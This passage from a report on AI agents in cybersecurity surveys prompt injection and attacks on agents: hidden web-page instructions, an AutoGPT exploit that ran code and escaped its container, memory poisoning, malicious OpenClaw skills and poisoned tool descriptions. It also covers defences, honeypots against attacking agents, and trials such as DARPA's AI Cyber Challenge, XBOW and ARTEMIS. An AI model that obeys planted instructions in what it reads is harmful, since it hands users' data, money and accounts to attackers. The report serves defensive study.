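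The firewall attacker lacked the skill to break into well-maintained targets and gave up on them. Some recent agents have been more persistent. Those used in the campaign against online shops spent hours on a subtle flaw after easier routes failed, and GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardened test network. Basic protections would probably still stop attackers who depend on weak passwords and old exploits, and these attackers are the main danger to a small firm. But as capable agents get cheaper, more attackers will be able to continue when easy methods fail.

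## Attacks on the agents themselves

A company that chooses good passwords and patches quickly can still be exposed if it installs an agent that holds many of those passwords and reads messages from strangers. An attacker who can influence what the agent reads may be able to use the agent's access without breaking into anything.

### Prompt injection

Suppose a customer asks an agent to compare the bakeries in town and recommend one for a birthday cake. One bakery has added a line to its website, in letters too faint for people to notice, asking AI assistants to recommend its cakes. The agent reads the line along with the prices and may follow it. At worst, the customer ends up with a disappointing cake. But if the agent can also read the customer's email and make payments, an attacker could use a similar line to try to make it forward private messages or send money.

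This works because a language model receives the customer's request and the bakery's web page as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably separates instructions from information. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of research on agent security. Programmers can often fix similar problems in older software by sending commands and data through separate channels, but a language model has only one channel.

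"Prompt injection" first meant tricks that users played on chatbots directly. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect kind, in which the attacker plants text where the model will probably look and never talks to the model. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could follow instructions on a web page that were invisible to the person viewing it. Greshake and colleagues warned of stolen data, false summaries and instructions that spread from one mailbox to the next. They also noted that the attack takes less technical skill than most earlier attacks on machine learning.

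Their paper came out in February 2023, the month before AutoGPT. Agents have since made the problem worse, because they can do more than a chatbot and remember more. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which covers 116 papers, notes that harm can come from a combination of actions that are each allowed. An agent may have permission to open a contract and to send email, but its owner does not want it to email the contract to a stranger. Planted text can also enter an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later. In one experiment that Chu cites, attempts to plant such memories through ordinary queries succeeded 98.2% of the time, though this figure measures how often the memories were stored, not how often they caused harm.

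### The flaws in AutoGPT

Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) describes an attack on an early agent through a single web page. In June 2023 the firm's researchers asked AutoGPT to summarise a website they controlled. Text on the site led the agent to run the researchers' code instead. After about a day of refinement, the attack worked more than 90% of the time.

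AutoGPT asked users to approve each command unless they had turned this off, so the attack needed a user who was careless or had approved several steps in advance. But the plan AutoGPT displayed did not reliably show what it would do next, and the researchers found that an attacker might be able to imitate its system messages. In some installations, the attacker's code could also escape from its container, the sealed-off part of the computer where AutoGPT ran, and take over the whole machine after a restart.

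The researchers reported the problems on June 14. New versions released on June 19 introduced another way to escape the sealed-off area, and by June 28 the developers had released a version that fixed both escapes and the flaw that allowed fake system messages. They could not fix the prompt injection itself. Positive Security saw no reliable solution as long as models could not cleanly separate data from instructions.

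Later flaws in AutoGPT were mostly of a more familiar kind:

- In 2024, a malicious website could send commands to the AutoGPT server of anyone who visited it, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-1879*, an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software.
- In January 2026, any logged-in user could run their own code on an AutoGPT server, as the US government's National Vulnerability Database records in NVD's *CVE-2026-24780*.
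- In February 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-26020* recorded a second route to the same result, which the first repair had left open.
- In June 2026, a logged-in user could reach private services on the server's internal network, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-56663*.

The developers have patched all four. Radical Notion's page *significant-gravitas autogpt Vulnerabilities* lists 29 AutoGPT flaws published since 2023. Twenty have a public exploit, but none is on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Attackers may have had little interest in AutoGPT servers, or nobody may have noticed the attacks.

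### OpenClaw

Far more people came to rely on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can read files, run programs and send messages. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. SecurityWeek reports that it was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, and that a foundation supported by OpenAI took over the project after Steinberger joined the company in February 2026. Cisco researchers called it "groundbreaking" but also "an absolute nightmare" for security.

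One early flaw let a malicious web page take control of a visitor's OpenClaw agent and disable its safety controls. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* says the developers issued a patch in late January 2026, a few days before the flaw became public on February 3, and reports no confirmed widespread exploitation.

By then, reports of flaws were arriving faster than a small team could read them. OpenClaw received 1,309 between January 10 and April 30, or about 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 as real and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. Many of these described the agent doing what it was designed to do, such as running commands. The maintainers have an incentive to reject embarrassing reports, but even they confirmed almost five real flaws a day.

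Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a flaw. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper, described how twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and made them fail badly. OpenClaw objected that the researchers had turned off the protections and that it designs each agent for one trusted person. Anyone else who can give the agent instructions shares its access to files and tools.

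This is a fair objection to the headlines, but users can also turn off the protections. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) notes that the settings let them disable both isolation and the check on who made an add-on. Version 2.0, released in August, let several people share one agent. It also added a sealed-off area for untrusted code, off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register.

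The code itself seems to have improved. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits, working with AI tools, confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. The developers fixed all the flaws they could act on. One recurring problem was that a long-running agent could keep access that its owner had already withdrawn.

### Malicious add-ons

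OpenClaw users can download "skills", add-ons that consist of written instructions and sometimes code, from a marketplace called ClawHub. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, an add-on has the same authority as the agent itself. Whoever wrote the add-on can therefore act through every account the agent is logged in to. The user may not have chosen the add-on, because the second most downloaded one on ClawHub lets an agent find and install others by itself, according to *VeriGrey* (2026).

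Criminals were quick to exploit add-ons for agents. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that in a campaign known as ClawHavoc, twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious add-ons, 677 of them from a single account. The add-ons imitated the names of popular ones and had inflated download counts. They stole passwords, cryptocurrency and the keys to paid AI models. Publishing an add-on required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

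Most of the malicious add-ons were ordinary malware distributed in a new way. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious add-ons from ClawHub and found that 86% offered a harmless-looking task but first required installing a fake supporting program. A few large campaigns accounted for much of the sample.

Estimates of how common malicious add-ons are vary widely. Koi Security, which discovered ClawHavoc, found that 12% of the add-ons it first examined were malicious. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that ran suspicious add-ons to see what they did, and confirmed far fewer malicious ones. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) used the marketplace's own automated verdicts. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports a larger count by the antivirus company ESET.

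| Count | Add-ons examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, ClawHub, early 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Study cited by *SKILLLITE*, several registries | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koc and colleagues, ClawHub, May 31, 2026 | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% |
| ESET, first half of 2026 | About 900,000 | More than 3,000 | About 0.33% |

Koi examined the marketplace when it was small and under attack. Later counts cover more add-ons, and the marketplace had probably removed many of the worst by then. The counts also use different definitions. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious add-ons on ClawHub by hand, counting copies separately, but its researchers didn't have time to check everything their scanner flagged.

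Automated checks are not very reliable either. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia, compared three scanners on the same add-ons. Of the add-ons that at least one scanner flagged, 82% were flagged by only one. VirusTotal, which combines dozens of antivirus programs, flagged 150 of the 206 malicious add-ons, while Nvidia's scanner, which looks for risky instructions and permissions, flagged 14. The marketplace also labelled 25,504 add-ons (38% of the total) "suspicious", often for having broad powers rather than for abusing them. In a single month, ClawHub's staff handled about 460 appeals from authors whose work the system had wrongly flagged.

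An add-on that passes inspection can turn malicious later. In August 2026 the security company Zenity (2026) announced that it had found dozens of malicious add-ons in public registries. It launched a service for detecting them the same day. Some were copies of genuine add-ons on skills.sh, a registry run by the company Vercel. The attackers kept these copies harmless until many people had downloaded them, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. One family reached 1.7 million installations, though this figure counts downloads rather than victims. Vercel and Microsoft removed the add-ons, but according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, users still had to delete their own copies.

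Carelessly written add-ons can be dangerous even if their developers meant no harm. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites a finding that 26% of about 31,000 public add-ons contained at least one vulnerability.

Similar problems affect the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. Each tool comes with a description that the agent reads to decide when to use it. Chu describes how a malicious tool provider can hide instructions in that description and quietly collect the user's data. A provider can also change the description after the user has approved the tool.

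### How often injection succeeds

AutoGPT's failure rate of over 90% came from one attack refined against one program. Newer models resist attacks better. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a test by the security company Gray Swan, which had selected particularly strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded against Opus 4.5 about one time in 20, compared with about one in eight for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

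The chance of at least one success against Opus 4.5 rose to about a third with ten attempts and to 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those figures would have been 38% and 99%, so here too some targets seem to resist almost any number of attempts while others fail quickly. An attacker can often find the vulnerable targets with little effort or risk, because publishing a hundred versions of a web page is easy and a failed injection may alert nobody.

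These models are a year old, and stronger ones may do better. The test also measures how agents handle skilled attacks, not how often they encounter them. The bakery customer could tolerate a 5% failure rate, but a bank whose agent reads a million messages from the public could not.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest precaution is to give an agent only the access it needs for the task, a principle called least privilege. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", points out that data theft requires three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Removing any one prevents the theft. For example, the bakery agent could browse the web without access to email. But many useful jobs, including answering email, need all three.

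Isolation limits the damage from code that an agent runs, but only if the isolation works and is switched on. AutoGPT's container failed to isolate the code, and OpenClaw 2.0's new protection for untrusted code was off by default. Isolation also does little to prevent misuse of accounts that the agent is supposed to use, so an agent whose job includes sending email can still send the wrong email from a sealed container.

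Human approval should catch that email, as long as the person reads it. But if an agent takes 300 steps and its owner spends ten seconds reviewing each one, the reviews take 50 minutes, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent. Owners who get tired of this may start approving everything. Asking only about payments, deletions and messages to strangers takes less time, but someone has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous.

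Separating instructions from data addresses the cause more directly. In 2025, researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich tested a system called CaMeL, in which one model writes a plan from the user's request without seeing any untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the information the plan needs. Ordinary software then checks each action against security rules. CaMeL completed 77% of the simulated office, banking and travel tasks in a test set called AgentDojo, with a guarantee that planted text could not break those rules. An unprotected agent completed 84%.

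Seven percentage points is a small loss in exchange for a guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't cover everything. The bakery's page could still give false information about its cakes, because the second model has to report what the page contains. The method also suits some jobs much better than others. Positive Security considered an earlier version of the idea for AutoGPT but rejected it, because AutoGPT was built to let the result of each step determine the next. An agent told to "do whatever my colleague's email asks" presents the same difficulty, since the instructions are in the data.

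Filtering for suspicious text and training models to ignore it reduce an agent's usefulness less, but neither guarantees protection. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In the original tests of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. A defence tested only against old attacks may therefore look much stronger than it is.

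Chu argues that a protection at one level of an agent, such as a filter on its input, can't detect an attack that enters at another level, such as its memory. None of the benchmarks in the survey measured attacks that unfold over several sessions. The survey leaves out most company reports and conference talks, so some unpublished defences may be better than it suggests.

### Misleading the attacker's agent

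Defenders can exploit the same weakness in a criminal's agent, for example with a honeypot, a fake system that exists only to attract intruders and record what they do.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, used a honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract attackers, to look for AI agents. The honeypot contained planted text that a language model would probably respond to and an ordinary attack program would not. The researchers also measured how quickly each visitor replied. Over about three months ending in early 2025, they recorded more than 8.1 million attack attempts, of which eight, or about one in a million, possibly came from AI agents.

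The count would have missed any agent that ignored the planted text, and it came from servers with nothing special to attract attackers. It is also out of date, and a similar honeypot would probably record many more agents after the agent-run campaigns of 2026. But the result suggests that agents were still rare among the automated attacks that reach every server on the internet, even though GPT-4 had already exploited real flaws in the laboratory.

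In 2024 a group at George Mason University tested Mantis, a system that tries to stop attacking agents by placing text in decoy services. The text makes an agent waste its time or expose the attacker's machine. Mantis succeeded in more than 95% of tests. Exposing the machine raises legal problems, because the machine the attacker is using may belong to another victim.

Decoys can work without planted instructions, as they did in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*'s simulated company networks. The steps that agents waste on decoys cost attackers money, but perhaps not enough to deter them. If nine out of ten attempts in the online-shop campaign hit decoys, the cost per break-in would rise from $50 to $500. An attacker who expected $2,000 from each victim would still make a profit.

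Misleading text will probably become less effective as models improve. To protect customers, AI companies train their models to ignore planted instructions, and criminals who use the same models get the same protection. Attackers can also study published traps and tell their agents to expect them. Some attackers have been careless so far, including those who left their own agent servers open to the internet, but defenders can't count on attackers staying careless.

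Attackers would find it harder to adopt the strongest protection against planted instructions. A system like CaMeL sets its plan before reading untrusted text, but an intruder usually has to see how the target responded to one step before planning the next. False passwords that raise an alarm when used should also remain useful, because even an agent that ignores every planted instruction has to try the passwords it finds.

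## Competitions and authorised trials

Laboratory tests use targets that researchers built, and incident reports miss attacks that nobody noticed. In three trials in 2025, agents worked with permission on real software or live networks. These trials came closer to real conditions and still recorded many of the failures. In the AI Cyber Challenge, automated systems found and patched flaws in open-source programs. An agent called XBOW reported flaws to companies that had invited such reports, and another called ARTEMIS competed with human professionals on a university network.

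### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the challenge from 2023 to August 2025. Seven of 42 teams reached the final. The organisers took 24 open-source programs, including the network analyser Wireshark, and planted 63 flaws in them. Most were new mistakes modelled on old ones, so that language models could not have memorised the answers. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent set of changes.

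The final lasted about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. As *PatchIsland* (2026) explains, the teams could not touch their systems once they had deployed them. The systems earned points for four kinds of work:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
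| A verdict on whether someone else's report of a flaw is genuine | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that correctly links these items for one flaw | Up to 7, or as low as −7 if wrong |

Late submissions earned as little as half the points. Wrong answers also lowered scores, but a system that was right only half the time on a task lost just 6% of its score for that task. The maintainers of a real program would be much less tolerant of wrong answers.

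According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Patches took an average of 45 minutes. The system built by Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, found 28 of the flaws (44%) and patched 19 (30%), so a software maker running it alone would have missed more than half.

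Many of the flaws were also fairly easy to find. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), written partly by organisers and members of the winning team, reports that ordinary fuzzing without a language model found 34 of the 63. The competitors found 22 that fuzzing missed. In 15 of those, the system had been told which part of the code had just changed. This is encouraging for software makers, who can check each change before any customer installs it.

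The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to crashes and other breakdowns. Wireshark alone needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped two of the leading systems. The last-placed system ran out of memory after producing more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

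A system can confirm many flaws by running the program on a suspect input and seeing whether it crashes. Confirming a patch is harder, because a patch can stop the crash without correctly fixing the flaw.

After the competition, Zhang and colleagues gave two general-purpose patching agents the 63 planted flaws and an input that triggered each one. Among the patches that passed every automatic check, 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some hid the symptom without fixing the flaw, and others changed what the program did. One patch stopped the crash in an image program but caused wrong colours along the edges of pictures.

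The best competitors did better, but 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of those from Trail of Bits were still wrong. Two other teams got more than two-thirds of their patches wrong, mostly in bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) describes a review of 630 AI-written patches after the competition, in which people found that 20% to 40% were wrong despite passing the automatic checks. Generating patches with several systems and selecting the most promising one helped, but people still needed to review the patches.

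This puts defenders at a disadvantage. An attacker can test an exploit by running it, while a software maker may not learn that a patch is wrong until customers complain or an attacker bypasses it.

### Real flaws and the released systems

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which the systems patched 12. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports 27 possible flaws, all of which engineers later reproduced. Woeste works for the organisation that coordinated the reports to maintainers.

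Not all 27 were security problems. The maintainers of one program, Apache POI, warn users to expect any kind of error when it opens a document, so they don't treat such errors as flaws. Maintainers had already fixed some of the others before the engineers tested them. A system that read each project's security policy first could have avoided some of these reports.

All seven teams agreed to make their systems open source, but many of the systems depended on the competition's cloud set-up. In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, adopted OSS-CRS, a program that lets people run them elsewhere. DARPA also offered the finalists $1.4 million in prizes to use their systems on important real software. By March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux and Android, and earned $830,000, an average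 of $10,000 per flaw.

One finalist, FuzzingBrain, later found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Woeste reports that maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. That is a good rate of repair, but the other 26 flaws were still unconfirmed or unpatched.

Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to use these systems. Theori, the firm that came third, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with "fewer than five" such organisations. Some operators could not get internal permission, and others thought their own staff were sufficient. Trail of Bits has had more success working with the US health department to look for flaws in medical devices. It had to build a new system for this, because device software usually comes without readable source code.

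### XBOW on HackerOne

HackerOne runs bug bounties and other reporting schemes for companies. In June 2025 XBOW, an agent from a start-up of the same name, reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard, which ranks participants by how many flaws they have found and how important each one is, according to co-founder Michiel Prins in The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025). *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reports that the agent also came first worldwide for the second quarter, after which the company stopped competing for rank.

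This kind of leaderboard rewards volume, and XBOW can test thousands of web applications at once, while a person has time for only a few. First place therefore shows that the agent found many flaws that companies cared about, but not that it could find flaws the best human researchers could not. Its rivals also had help from AI, since Prins said that nearly all human hackers now use it.

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of almost all of the agent's roughly 1,060 reports:

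| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Accepted and fixed | 130 |
| Accepted but not fixed | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| "Informative", with no repair required | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

Companies had accepted 433 (49%) of the 886 reports they had decided on. Duplicates usually describe real flaws too, and counting them raises the share to 72%. XBOW also writes that the companies confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but its own figures contradict this. The false alarm rate was between 4%, counting only "not applicable" reports, and 28%, counting "informative" ones as well. Many of the "informative" reports described real weaknesses that a company's rules excluded.

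These rates apply to the agent and its human reviewers together. HackerOne's policy on automated tools required XBOW's security staff to review each finding before submitting it. XBOW does not report how many findings they rejected, so the agent's own false-alarm rate was probably higher. Staff also helped to interpret the companies' rules, but one company removed XBOW from its scheme because the scheme did not allow automatic scanners.

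XBOW ran automatic checks on each finding before it reached the staff, and some of these checks used no language model. For one common type of flaw, XBOW used an ordinary browser to visit the site and test whether the attack worked. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW argued that people should not trust a language model's report of a flaw without checking it, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

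The duplicates give a rough estimate of Rescorla's *p*, the probability that someone else will find the same flaw. Somebody had already reported 208 (32%) of the 641 flaws that were accepted or marked as duplicates. The true figure is probably higher, because others may have found some of the remaining flaws later or kept them secret. In the earlier example, reporting was worthwhile only if *p* exceeded 83%, but that example concerned software that customers must patch themselves. When a company repairs its own website, it protects all its users at once, so reporting can be worthwhile even if *p* is low.

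### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

Lin and colleagues ran the ARTEMIS study on the computer science networks of a large research university. Each of the ten professionals received $2,000 and an ordinary student-level account, and agreed to work for about ten hours. ARTEMIS is a harness in which a supervising agent assigns work to other agents and a separate component checks their findings. It ran for 16 hours, and the researchers scored the first ten. The score combined the severity of each flaw with the difficulty of finding and exploiting it.

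| Participant | Place | Reports | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several companies' models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 3 | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

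The gap between second and third place is too small to mean much, especially since the researchers scored only one run of each version of ARTEMIS. The choice of harness seems to have mattered more here than on GAIA. GPT-5 came seventh when run in ARTEMIS, 11th in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and last in CyAgent, an older research harness. Two other agents refused the task, although the same models did not refuse when run in ARTEMIS.

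ARTEMIS ran up to eight agents at once, so it could follow several leads while a person followed one. It also found a flaw in an old server that the professionals missed because their browsers refused to load the server's login page. But it had trouble with tasks that required a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that gave them control of a Windows machine, while ARTEMIS reported minor problems on the same system and moved on. In another case, it mistook a failed login for a successful one.

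The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each flaw at one or more hint levels. This agrees with the laboratory tests in which agents exploited flaws more easily than they found them.

Even skilled testers missed many flaws. The professionals made 69 valid reports of 49 different flaws. Most of them found the same two, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. The best professional found 13 of the 49, or 27%. A university that hired only that person and fixed everything they reported would still have had at least 36 different flaws on its network.

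No one seems to have published a repeat of this comparison on a live network with 2026 models. Newer agents would probably score higher, judging by their results on AISI's Zero Energy network. Other evidence from 2026 is more mixed. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes contests on the training site Hack The Box in which teams using AI worked faster, but the top human team solved more challenges. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) covers a review of 111 studies in which agents lost track of passwords and routes between the stages of an attack. Reviews lag behind the newest models, so this weakness may already be less common.

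### The cost of a useful finding

| | AI Cyber Challenge | XBOW | ARTEMIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Real code, mostly planted flaws | Companies' live systems | A live university network |
| False alarms or errors | 16% and 21% of patches from the top two teams | 4% to 28% of reports with a decision | 18% or 45% of reports, depending on the models |
| Human involvement | None during the final | Staff reviewed every report | Observers watched for dangerous actions |
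| Published cost | $359,000 for all seven teams | None | $59 or $18 per hour, depending on the models |

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task is any successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle, so one flaw could count several times for each team. The $359,000 works out to about $4,500 for each of the 79 different flaws, planted and real, that the systems found, and about $6,500 for each flaw they patched. Neither figure includes the two years the teams spent building their systems. A company would run one system instead of seven, which would cost less but find fewer flaws.

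Lin and colleagues compare the AI agent ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Over ten hours, the $59 version cost about $66 per valid finding and the $18 version about $30. At $60 an hour, the professionals would average about $87 per valid finding, and the best of them would cost $46. Both versions were therefore cheaper per finding than the average professional, but only the $18 version was cheaper than the best.

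These figures also leave out the work of supervising the agents and checking their results. One of the researchers watched every ARTEMIS session, ready to stop it, and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. When Zhang and colleagues tested their two patching agents, the models cost $222 and $120, but checking each agent's patches took a person a week. At $60 an hour, that week would cost $2,400, or between 11 and 20 times as much as the models.

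An attacker can skip most of this checking. If five of an agent's 11 findings are false, the attacker loses a little time on each false one, while a maintainer has to investigate all 11 before deciding what to repair. Cheaper models will cut a defender's total costs much less than an attacker's unless checking also becomes cheaper.

### What the owners' permission changed

In all three trials, the owners or organisers made the work easier. The AI Cyber Challenge scored only projects that came with a ready-made program for feeding test inputs to the code, which excluded five. XBOW tested companies that had asked for reports of flaws and published rules about what to test. The university's IT staff knew about the ARTEMIS study and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the study can't show whether an agent would have escaped detection.

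Permission also came with restrictions. The ARTEMIS study banned anything that might damage the network, as well as phishing and other deception, so testers could not trick the help desk over the phone as a criminal could. Ten hours is also short for a professional test, which usually lasts one to two weeks, and a criminal can take longer still.

Most of these conditions make the trials a poor guide to real attacks but a fairly good guide to defence. A software maker that searches its own code always has permission, and it can prepare test programs and tell its staff what to expect. Under such conditions, agents in 2025 could already find serious flaws at a price many companies could afford.

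Repairs were less certain. The university, whose IT staff worked with the researchers, fixed every flaw before Lin and colleagues published. Companies on HackerOne had invited XBOW's reports, but by the time of XBOW's account they had fixed the flaws in only 130 of the 433 they accepted. DARPA's 45-minute figure covers only the time a system took to submit a patch, which maintainers would still have to accept and users would have to install.

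## What software firms find in their own code

Microsoft, Google and Mozilla each fixed more security flaws in their own software in their busiest months of 2026 than in all of 2025, and all three gave AI much of the credit. The firms count different things, so it is harder to tell how much safer their products have become.

### From suspicion to patch

Microsoft (2026) calls its version of this work "agentic red teaming" and has built it into software development, so that agents can catch flaws while programmers are still writing the code. The details differ from firm to firm, but there are roughly eight steps:

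1. Staff choose the code to search.
2. Agents read the code and propose flaws.
3. Agents try to trigger each suspected flaw on an isolated machine, where a successful attack does no harm.
4. Staff or agents rank the confirmed flaws by severity.
5. A programmer or an agent writes a patch.
6. Automatic tests check that the patch removes the flaw and breaks nothing else.
7. A person reviews the patch.
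8. The firm releases it.

Agents can miss a flaw if nobody picks the faulty code for them to search. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, staff and automatic signals select parts of the Firefox browser, and each agent then searches one file on its own temporary machine. Mozilla plans to have agents check every code change as programmers submit it, which would make the search depend less on that selection.

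False alarms used to make the second step impractical. Mozilla tried it with older models, including GPT-4, but got too many false reports to expand the work. It credits the improvement since then to better models and to harnesses that let an agent write and run tests. An agent that can't reproduce a suspected flaw drops it, so fewer false reports reach the engineers.

Microsoft's system, code-named MDASH, divides the work among more than 100 specialised agents that run on several models. Some look for flaws, while others argue for and against each one, merge duplicates or try to trigger the flaw. Several of its builders came from Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge.

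Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) is unusually open about where this process goes wrong. Microsoft tested MDASH on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 real flaws from open-source software, and examined the 52 cases in which it failed:

| Stage | Failures | A typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 8 | The agents looked in the wrong part of the program |
| Debate | 10 | The first agents described a real flaw too vaguely, so the others rejected it |
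| Proof | 34 | The agents could not build a working demonstration in time |

Newer models solved up to 23 of the 52. Microsoft says proof is the main bottleneck in real use as well. But CyberGym gives the agents a description of each flaw, which makes the search much easier than in practice. A firm searching its own code has no record of the flaws that no agent suspects, so it may underestimate how often the search fails.

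Claude Mythos Preview is more reliable at judging whether a flaw is real than how serious it is. By May 2026, outside security firms, helped in a few cases by Anthropic, had checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 1,587 of these (91%) were real but only 1,094 (62%) deserved the rating. If a firm relied on the model's ratings, more than a third of the reported flaws it treated as most urgent would be less serious or not real.

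Low ratings can mislead too, because an attacker can sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency who now advises Anthropic, told the news organisation ProPublica that Microsoft may be underestimating this risk by fixing the most severe flaws first. Microsoft replied that it has long accounted for such combinations.

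The remaining steps depend heavily on people. Even the best system in the AI Cyber Challenge got 16% of its patches wrong. At that rate, a firm that released 1,000 patches a month without review would ship 160 bad ones. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's recent effort, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases.

### Firefox

Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. It had found 271 of them with Mythos Preview and fixed those in a single release, Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41. Mozilla's staff found the other 111, roughly a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third by older methods such as fuzzing. Mozilla therefore found about 345 of the 423 flaws, or 82%, with AI agents.

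When Mozilla first announced the 271 flaws, it gave no breakdown by severity. In *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*, SecurityWeek noted that Mozilla's notice credited Claude with only three numbered flaws, and inferred that many of the rest were probably minor. Mozilla later explained that it groups flaws found by its own staff under shared numbers, and that the three credited to Claude came from an earlier batch. It had rated 180 of the 271 (66%) high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

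However, a flaw can get a high rating even if an attacker couldn't have used it to take over someone's computer. Mozilla gives this rating when a flaw causes certain kinds of memory error during ordinary browsing, and doesn't usually build an exploit to check whether an attacker could use it. This avoids dismissing a dangerous flaw by mistake and leaves more time for repairs, but it means the 180 flaws are only possible dangers. Firefox also has several layers of protection, so an attacker normally needs to combine several flaws.

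Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found all 271 flaws. But the agents could search far more code than the few people with that level of skill. Two of the flaws that Mozilla has described publicly were 15 and 20 years old, and years of fuzzing and human review had missed them both.

One way to test whether flaws run out is to have a newer agent search code that an older one has already searched, and Firefox provides a rough version of this test. Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws for Firefox 150 as Claude Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148, so Opus 4.6 cannot have found most of the flaws. But Mozilla had also built a new harness and was running many more searches, so the newer model explains only part of the increase. Repeating the test with the same harness and an even newer model would be more informative. Mozilla says it has not yet found all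 the flaws.

The records of the agents' failures were also encouraging. Researchers had repeatedly used one technique to escape from the part of Firefox that isolates web pages, so Mozilla changed the browser's design to block the technique altogether instead of repairing each case. The agents tried the technique many times in 2026, and the new design stopped them. Unlike a patch for a single flaw, a change like this can protect against flaws that nobody has found yet.

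### Microsoft and Google

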